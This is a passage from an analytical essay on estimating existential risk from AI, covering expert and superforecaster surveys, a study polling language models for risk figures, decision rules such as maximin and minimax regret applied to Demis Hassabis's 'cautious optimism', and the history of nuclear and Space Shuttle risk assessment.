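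Some of the survey's other forecasts can now be checked. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a famous open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, only three years later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The forecast hasn't strictly failed, because the survey asked about AI working alone and Alpöge guided part of the work, but it was clearly far too slow.

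The researchers' mistakes about mathematics don't show that they are wrong about extinction, but they make it odd that their answer about extinction has barely changed. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both the 2016 and 2023 rounds of the survey, although AI had changed enormously in between. Respondents may be using 5% more as a customary way of saying "unlikely, but worth worrying about" than as an estimate.

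### Making forecasters argue

A tournament should produce better estimates than surveys that collect first impressions, because it gives people time, opponents and a reason to be careful. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting on short-term questions. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, explained their reasoning, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another.

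In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. The groups were proportionally further apart on extinction caused by AI, with medians of 3% and 0.38%. Individual answers about AI differed far more, with the middle 90% running from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero.

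Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The participants had plenty of time and incentives to listen, so their continued disagreement supports Hassabis better than the quarrel between Hinton and LeCun does. It also counts against the hope that experts will agree once they have heard all the arguments.

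There are reasons to discount both groups' estimates. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to become experts on it. Forty-two percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as one of the world's most important problems. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next few months, for which predicting no dramatic change is usually right.

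By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
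| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent, when the same burst of progress produced all four. The evidence is still a good reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI will improve.

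The experts' success in predicting rapid AI progress is a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction. They were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts seem to have expected rapid change in general, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

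The organisers found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on the long-term risks. The forecasters' track records therefore don't help a reader choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, although the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI and had them work together to find out why. The "concerned" group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 170 times less. The exercise defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse with no recovery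 for at least a million years, a stricter standard than most people apply when they quote a p(doom).

Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between them by only about one point. So even if the next few years bring clear answers, they expect to keep disagreeing almost as much as before.

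The two groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm meant extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such harm will happen this century and whether it will be final.

The institute's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the typical expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

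| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans, in physical tasks too | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are estimates of the chance of mass death, which is different from existential risk. Humanity could recover from mass death, and an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe while killing few people. But the question is better designed than most because it separates how dangerous AI would be from how soon it will arrive. Hassabis expects AGI by about 2029, which is close to the rapid scenario, for which the typical expert estimates a one-in-ten chance of mass death by 2100.

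The earlier division between superforecasters and experts disappeared when they forecast smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Forecasters will be able to learn from events of that size.

Opinion is also changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the panel's previous round, found that both groups had over nine months raised their expectations of AI's impact. The updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points of it due to AI. The tournament's experts also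 put the risk from AI at 3% in 2022, but the Metaculus figure is an average of forecasts by volunteers who will never find out whether they were right.

### Asking the language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the version of Grace and colleagues' question that had no time limit, using the same wording and repeating each query five times. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much.

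Nearly all of the 241 models gave estimates of about 10%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 241 experts working separately, because developers train the models on much the same text, including published surveys and arguments about p(doom). Treating each model's answer as separate confirmation is like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and that estimates varied less among the more recent models.

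A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* of them is worth as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 241/121, or about two. Nobody knows the actual correlation, because nobody knows the true risk and so nobody can measure the errors. The formula applies to people as well, and the tournament's experts, many of whom had read the same books and gone to the same meetups, were worth fewer than 89 independent opinions.

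Some of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, with a typical estimate of 7% from the cheapest and 13.2% from the most expensive. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best estimate but raised the top of the range it gave. Kauk considers it possible that the more capable models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities that people lack, but says the data don't show this. Better models may just reproduce the warnings in the literature more faithfully. Testing this would mean training a model without any published estimates and asking it the same question.

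The study also used a single English prompt, and the human survey shows that a few words can change the answers considerably. For now, the 10% is best read as a summary of what people have written about the risk, and it greatly understates how much they disagree.

### What the spread does to "non-negligible"

Hassabis is right to distrust any single figure. Carlsmith's total ranges from 1% to 40%, depending on which of the values he finds reasonable are used. The researchers' answers change with the wording of the question, and two groups of careful people argued for months but still gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of 100. Nobody has found a test that shows which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in 2024, and the evidence since then has strengthened it.

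It is less clear that the same estimates support his claim that the risk is "probably non-negligible". If negligible means below one in 10,000, even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 12 times that threshold, and the median AI researcher put it at 500 times. But estimates too unreliable to show that the risk is 5% might also be too unreliable to show that it is above 0.01%, since everyone could be making the same mistake. People seldom write 0.001% in a survey unless something prompts them to, and the college graduates' answers fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands after they saw some examples of small odds.

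The best answer to this worry comes from the superforecasters, who were used to working with probabilities, had months to think, and disagreed strongly with the people who feared AI most. They were well placed to find any good argument for a risk of one in a million, and a few of them may have believed one. As a group, they still put the chance of extinction by AI at about one in 260. The sceptics in the later collaboration, most of them superforecasters, gave about one in 800 for a category that included unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

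Like someone who is unsure about Yudkowsky, someone who is unsure about the concerned group can't treat the risk as tiny. Even if there is no risk when the group's 20% estimate is wrong, they would have to be more than 99.95% confident that it is wrong to put the overall probability below one in 10,000.

The check on the tournament makes confidence like that very hard to defend. It found no link between accuracy and low estimates of the risk, and the experts predicted the pace of AI more accurately than the superforecasters did. A follower of Knight could still refuse to assign any probability to the concerned group being right. But Hassabis has already made such a judgement by saying "probably", and the evidence favours it.

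If Hassabis chose to give a range, he could also find reasons for both ends in the collaboration, whose members defended estimates of about 0.1% and 20% against able opponents.

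## What can be decided without a number

Hassabis thinks people can choose a sensible course without knowing how large the risk is. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that cautious optimism is "the only rational, sensible approach" given so much uncertainty and "huge stakes both ways". A year later he still called it "the sensible and correct strategy", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. He means building AI for its benefits while doing far more to understand and reduce its dangers.

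Other people face the same uncertainty and conclude that everyone should slow down or stop. Hassabis's argument therefore needs more than uncertainty and high stakes, and decision theory can help identify what is missing.

### Why a non-zero risk settles nothing

Almost every risk is non-zero. Nobody can show that making a new vaccine, or refusing to make it, has zero chance of causing a disaster.

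Pascal's mugging, the problem Alexander warned about, shows what happens if any chance at all is reason enough to act. Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him and refuses, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. When it reaches 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life, Pascal hands over the wallet. If losing it would cost him one happy day, the trade has a positive expected value as long as the mugger has more than a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of keeping his word.

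Once Pascal admits that the chance that the mugger will deliver isn't zero, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the low odds. Some philosophers would block this by limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. Others argue that larger promises are less believable, so the probability should shrink as the reward grows.

Reasoning from tiny chances also supports opposite policies equally well. AI might kill everyone, but stopping AI might also lead to extinction if people needed it to survive an engineered plague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a rule that rules out any option with a "non-zero probability" of an outcome worse than some fixed level. If extinction counts as such an outcome, no option is allowed, including doing nothing.

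The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the same complaint about the strongest versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before it is proven. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, for example, says activities should not go ahead when their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". Applied to AI, that rule would mean an immediate halt. Sunstein calls such a principle "literally paralyzing", because inaction also has risks, so the principle forbids it too. He thinks people overlook the risks of inaction partly because they notice losses more than missed gains, and partly because they assume nature is kind if left alone. Hassabis doesn't make that assumption, since he says he would be really worried for humanity without AI.

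Supporters of precaution mostly accept that it doesn't apply to every conceivable threat. According to Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the principle agree that a threat has to be "a realistic possibility, rather than a far-fetched fantasy". A realistic threat can still be fairly unlikely. People reasonably insure their homes against fire, although the chance of a serious fire in any one year is well below 1%. So calling the risk "non-zero" adds nothing to Hassabis's argument, which needs the risk to be "non-negligible".

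### A worked example

Suppose humanity could act as one and choose between racing to build advanced AI, building it with care, and halting. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Success is worth 50, catastrophe −100, and halting 0. Racing has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. Building with care halves that probability but subtracts 3 from the value of either outcome.

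| Choice | Value if all goes well | Value in a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 50 | −100 | *p* | 50 − 150*p* |
| Care | 47 | −103 | *p*/2 | 47 − 75*p* |
| Halt | 0 | (none) | 0 | 0 |

Care has a higher expected value than racing if

47 − 75*p* > 50 − 150*p*, which is the same as *p* > 3/75 = 4%.

Halting is better than care only if *p* is above 47/75, or about 63%. Anyone who is sure the risk is between 4% and 63% can therefore choose care without a more exact estimate. Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" would be enough, because both figures fall within that range.

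Regulators already use this method. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say how likely each figure is, but the rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis and notes that it works only if people can put some bounds on their uncertainty.

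Hassabis's words don't bound the risk tightly enough to settle the example. "Probably non-negligible" might imply a risk of one in 20,000, which is far below 4%, so whether care is better than racing would depend on where in his range the risk lies. How far he has to narrow that range depends on how much we give up by taking care. If we gave up 1 instead of 3, care would be worthwhile above a risk of 1.3%, and if we gave up 10, above 13%.

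The choice also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. In the example, it is only twice as bad as success is good, but someone who counts all the people who would never be born might put extinction at −10,000. Care would then be better than racing if the risk were above 0.06%, and halting would be better than care if it were above about 0.9%. At Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, that person should want AI development to stop. The argument that there are "huge stakes both ways" supports cautious optimism only if the good and bad outcomes are roughly comparable in size, and Hassabis has never said how he compares them.

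### Judging each option by its worst case

A person who could say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 30% would get no verdict from expected value, because racing is best at the bottom of that range and care is best at the top. One answer is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, adapted it to people who have a set of credences instead of one. (The journal version appeared in 1989.)

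To explain why many people avoid unknown odds, as they do with Ellsberg's urn, Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that a person judges each bet by the lowest expected value that any probability in the set gives it. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

*J*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of the expected value of *u*(*f*) under *P*,

where *C* is the set of probabilities and *u* measures how good each outcome is.

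Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences meet five conditions must choose as if they followed this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as never preferring an option that is worse in every state of the world. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as attractive as either. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back has an even chance of winning, whatever the mix. A person following the rule can prefer this hedge to simply picking a colour.

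The worked example gives these expected values at different levels of risk:

| Choice | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 50 | 49.9 | 5 | −100 |
| Care | 47 | 46.9 | 24.5 | −28 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the range is 0.1% to 30%, the lowest values are 5 for racing, 24.5 for care and 0 for halting, so someone using maximin would choose care. If the range is 0 to 100%, the lowest values are −100, −28 and 0, so they would choose halting.

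This is awkward for anyone who reads Hassabis as saying that no probability exists. If he had no idea how large the risk was, maximin would lead him to stop building AI. He avoids that only because he has an upper limit in mind. His public statements suggest bounds of one in 20,000 and one in two. With those bounds, the lowest values are −25 for racing, 9.5 for care and 0 for halting, so care is the maximin choice. The lower bound does not affect this result. A person with these values who follows maximin will prefer care to halting as long as they are sure that the risk is below 63%.

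An older, harsher form of maximin ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. These are −100 for racing, −103 for care (a catastrophe plus the 3 lost by taking care that failed to prevent it) and 0 for halting. Halting therefore ranks first, racing second and care last, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Under this rule, knowing that the risk is non-zero would be enough to choose halting, which is a good reason not to use the rule without further conditions.

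As *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains, people may concentrate on the worst case because they don't know the odds, or because they care more about bad outcomes even when they do. Hassabis argues from the first reason. Someone with the second could know that the risk was exactly 5% and still want far more caution than expected value supports.

### Judging each option by its regret

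Maximin gives no weight to what people lose by being too careful. In the early 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that counts this loss, now called minimax regret. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

At a risk of 30%, for example, care is the best choice in the worked example and is worth 24.5. Racing is worth 5, so its regret is 19.5. The full set of regrets is:

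| Choice | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 19.5 | 100 |
| Care | 3 | 2.9 | 0 | 28 |
| Halt | 50 | 49.9 | 24.5 | 0 |

If *p* is between 0.1% and 30%, the maximum regret is 19.5 for racing, 2.9 for care and 49.9 for halting. If *p* can be anything from 0 to 100%, the figures are 100, 28 and 50. Only the ends of each range matter, because the expected values change linearly with *p*. Care has the smallest maximum regret in both ranges, so someone who follows this rule can choose it without knowing anything about *p*.

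That is the best formal support for Hassabis's conclusion, but it depends on care halving the risk, whatever the risk is. If people instead compare the outcomes in each possible world, including one where AI is disastrous however careful they are, the largest regret is 147 for racing, 103 for care and 50 for halting, so they should halt.

Philosophers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is more cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate will save it. The lake's death counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5. The worst result of adding it is a dead lake and sick animals, at −17, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But the regret is 5 if people add the chemical and it fails, and 7 if they don't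 add it when it would have worked, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks that a truly precautionary person would leave the lake alone. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to missed benefits. Hassabis, who counts every undiscovered cure as a loss, would have reason to agree with them.

Under minimax regret, though, an option that nobody would choose can affect which of the others comes out best. Suppose halting is worth 10 instead of 0 and the risk could be anything from 0 to 100%. The largest regret is then 38 for care and 40 for halting, so care comes out best. Now suppose governments ban racing. Care becomes the best remaining option at zero risk, so halting's largest regret falls to 37, below care's 38, and halting comes out best. It is hard to see why people should give up AI because a course that nobody was going to take has been banned.

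### When it makes sense to prepare for the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to say when people should use maximin. In his example, which Sunstein quotes, one option brings you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to risk the bullet for an extra $50.

Gardiner took three conditions from Rawls and added a fourth. Maximin makes sense if:

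1. people have no reliable probabilities;
2. they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the threats are realistic.

Hassabis accepts the first, third and fourth conditions for AI, at least if "non-negligible" means realistic. He rejects the second because he hopes for too much from AI to care little about giving it up. Gardiner thought climate change met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. For Hassabis, halting AI would be a much greater sacrifice.

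A supporter of a halt can reply that stopping now only postpones the benefits. If people can build AI safely in thirty years, they lose only thirty years of those benefits. Whether AI meets Gardiner's second condition therefore depends partly on how long a halt would last.

Sunstein defends maximin against two common criticisms. Economists have said that only someone infinitely afraid of risk would follow it, but he answers that they are assuming people know the odds. Milton Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds, and people often don't know them either. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that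 AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

Sunstein's own objections concern cost. If guarding against a disaster is nearly free, nobody needs a special rule to justify it, and if it is expensive, Gardiner's second condition usually fails. A society that applied maximin to every unknown hazard could also spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a danger it knew to be 90% likely. Sunstein writes in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive in some circumstances. He also notes that Gardiner once recommended applying it to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster to nuclear power, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

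Sunstein suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by guarding against it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. He concludes that if a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures", including against AI. But he also warns regulators not to give up possible "miracles". This is close to Hassabis's position, except that Sunstein thinks decision theory can't pick out a single right answer in the hardest cases, whereas Hassabis claims to have found the only rational one.

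### Looking for where a policy fails

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that no single rule captures what cautious people do, and instead offers a handful of practices from navigation. Robust decision making is a more systematic alternative to a single rule. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the policy researcher Lempert (2025) presents it as a way "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

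Analysts use computers to test a proposed policy against many plausible futures. They find the conditions in which it does badly, then look for changes that would make it less vulnerable. In *Climate-related Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Weaver describes this as asking when policies might fail instead of "What is most likely to happen?" *Sustainable decision making in climate change adaptation* defines a robust policy as one that performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any one of them.

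The worked example is small enough to test by hand. Care might remove more or less than half of the risk, so this table shows which choice has the highest expected value under different assumptions:

| Risk from racing | Care removes 10% of it | Care removes 50% | Care removes 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Race | Race | Race |
| 10% | Race | Care | Care |
| 30% | Care | Care | Care |
| 50% | Halt | Care | Care |
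| 90% | Halt | Halt | Care |

Care is the best choice in most of the table, and where racing is better, it is better by at most 3. Care fails seriously where the risk is high and care does little to reduce it. If the risk is 90% and care removes a tenth of it, care is worth −74.5, while halting is worth 0.

Analysts would then look for a way to change course before that happens. People could start carefully, keep checking whether safety methods work, and stop if they don't. Hassabis has proposed something similar, and according to The Decoder, the standards body he wants could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a system capable of killing everyone might give no clear warning. An adaptive plan depends on reliable warning signs, and developers would have to agree on what counts as one before commercial pressure gave them a reason to dismiss it.

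### Halting, slowing down or going ahead

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence everywhere, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips. Their conclusion follows from their view of the risk, because halting beats care in the example whenever *p* is above 63%. But someone much less sure of doom could reach the same conclusion by following maximin and refusing to put any upper limit on *p*.

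Bengio's position is in between, since he would in effect slow or stop the most dangerous work and let safer work continue. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. He hasn't called for an end to all AI research, and his organisation, LawZero, is trying to build systems that make predictions without pursuing goals.

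Hassabis would continue developing AI, but carefully. He and those who hold the alternative views all think the stakes are enormous, but they disagree about how much would be lost by delaying, whether care would prevent disaster, and whether a halt would last.

**The cost of delay.** If Hassabis is right that humanity would be in trouble without AI, halting is worth less than 0. If people could return to AI later and build it safely, halting is worth more than 0, because they would keep some of the benefits. This changes the result a good deal:

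| Value of halting | Halting beats care if *p* is above | Maximin or minimax regret, range 0.1% to 30% | Maximin, range 0 to 100% | Minimax regret, range 0 to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −30 | Never | Care | Care | Care |
| 0 | 63% | Care | Halt | Care |
| 20 | 36% | Care | Halt | Halt |
| 40 | 9% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Every rule favours proceeding with care if a world without AI is valued as low as −30, and a halt if halting would preserve most of what AI could bring. The second result holds even for someone whose range for the risk goes no higher than 30%.

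As a rough calculation, suppose very generously that AI would prevent all of the world's 60 million or so annual deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then lose 60 million lives out of about 8.2 billion, or 0.7%. So even if future generations are ignored, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the delay has to remove about a fourteenth of it. If the risk is below 0.7%, even removing all of it wouldn't justify a year's delay on these assumptions. Hassabis therefore has to judge the size of the risk here, because someone who believes it is 10% should be much more willing to wait than someone who believes it is 0.1%.

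People can study **whether care reduces the risk** without waiting for a catastrophe, and the answer can matter more than *p*. In the example, care that removed more than about 69% of the risk would be better than halting, even if racing made catastrophe certain. If care removed none of the risk, it would waste 3.

Amodei is hopeful that care will work. In the World Economic Forum's recording of his debate with Hassabis at Davos, he says the risk to humanity's survival in this period is one that "if we all work together we can address", partly by learning to control AI through science. Yudkowsky and Soares think that careful developers using present methods would fail almost as surely as careless ones. Hassabis told Fridman that some of the problems may turn out to be far easier than people thought and others harder than anyone now guesses. But if nobody knows how controllable AI will be,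 he needs some further reason to think care will work before he can call it the only rational approach.

**Whether a halt would hold.** Suppose that racing carries an 80% risk. Racing is then worth −70, care −13 and a perfect halt 0. But if there is a one in four chance that the halt collapses and somebody races, its value falls to

0.25 × (−70) = −17.5,

which is worse than care. An unreliable treaty could therefore be a bad choice even for someone who is nearly as worried as Yudkowsky.

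Care has the same weakness, because a careful developer can't protect anyone from a careless rival. If care were just as likely to collapse into a race after people had made sacrifices for it, the value of care would fall to −28 and halting would be the better choice again. Hassabis partly accepts this weakness. He told Fridman that controlling misuse may require the United States and China to agree on some basic standards, and that he hopes for international cooperation in the final steps towards AGI but finds it hard to imagine in the current political climate. If countries could reach and enforce an agreement strict enough to make everyone careful, they might also be able to enforce a halt, at least for the largest training runs.

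Together, these points give Hassabis a reasonable case for care if he thinks that the risk is probably between a few percent and about a half, that safety work can remove a large share of it, and that a halt would have serious downsides or be unreliable. Someone who doubts any of these things could reasonably choose differently. The case doesn't require optimism, since someone who put the risk from racing at 60% would have good reason to be gloomy but would still choose care in the original example, where it is worth 2.

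Being careful also requires developers to change what they do now. Hassabis calls caution the only rational course, but he thinks there is far too little safety research, so by his own account developers are closer to racing than to being cautious.

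## How engineering and AI safety rules treat risks that are hard to quantify

Rules for AI developers have to specify how much care is enough, a problem engineers faced with other dangerous machines long before AI. One obvious comparison is nuclear power, which The Irish Times recommended in the headline *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). Nuclear regulators started without probabilities, then adopted them, and later learned which ones they could trust.

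### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

Until the 1970s, American nuclear regulators picked the worst accidents they considered credible, such as a sudden break in a reactor's largest cooling pipe, and required each plant to have safety systems that could cope with them. They could do this without knowing how likely a break was, but they couldn't tell whether they were preparing for the accidents that mattered most.

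Probabilistic risk assessment is an attempt to find out. Analysts start with a disaster and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, drawing them as a fault tree. Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if the electricity supply fails, or if both of its two pumps fail. The supply fails one time in 1,000 and each pump one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the chance that cooling fails is about

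1/1,000 + 1/10,000 = 0.11%.

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, a break with no emergency cooling should happen about once in 900,000 years.

The tree also shows what to fix. Halving the failure rate of both pumps would reduce the chance of losing cooling by only 7%, while halving the electricity supply's failure rate would reduce it by 45%.

The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a fire or a technician making the same mistake on both, both pumps fail about one time in 1,000. The chance of losing cooling roughly doubles, and pump failures contribute about as much to it as electricity failures.

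Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the first full assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. His team analysed two American reactors and put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In the summary, the part most people read, they compared 100 reactors to meteorites and estimated that each had a one in a million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more.

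Seven months before the final version came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The systems were supposed to back each other up, but their cables ran through the same place.

The regulator asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that they couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistics were poor, and it was very hard to account for failures that shared a cause. They also thought the summary described the study badly. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

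But Lewis's group liked the method and wanted the regulator to use it more. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break everyone was preparing for, and the group complained that regulators had not changed their priorities. Two months after the regulator disowned the overall figure, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

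The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked the cores of five reactors. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years, which works out to one wrecked core per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the rate in Rasmussen's study. The difference shows that an estimate for two American plants is little help in predicting the next meltdown. It doesn't quite refute Rasmussen, because the Chernobyl reactor was a very different design and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

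American nuclear regulators kept calculating accident risk but relied less on the total. In 1986 they adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and they use a core-damage rate of one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark. They also use fault trees to decide which repairs and inspections matter most. They still require several layers of protection at every plant, however low its calculated risk, in case the calculation is wrong.

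### The Space Shuttle

During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the figure would do "irreparable harm" if it became public, and stopped the work. The estimate was far too pessimistic, since six of the seven attempts succeeded and the crew of the seventh got home alive.

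NASA then relied mainly on lists of parts whose failure could destroy the spacecraft. In 1982 engineers put the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets on the list of the most critical parts, because hot gas could get past the rubber seals. But the list had hundreds of other items and didn't show which were most likely to fail. Managers granted the joints a waiver. In January 1986 one of the seals failed on the Shuttle's 25th flight and *Challenger* broke apart, killing seven people.

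The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The high figures came from working engineers and the low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed about once in 25 flights.

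Feynman later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the main engine. The engineers put it at around one in 200 or 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and that he judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. Feynman told him that this explained how he had reached his confidence but not how confident he was. The manager then said he was 100% confident that the engine would not cause a failure and, when pressed, lowered that by one in 100,000.

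So the manager who said that nobody could quantify the risk was acting on a number, and it was a terrible one. His case shows why someone might keep asking for a number, but it doesn't show that Hassabis is doing the same, since Hassabis's answer is a warning and the manager's was a reassurance.

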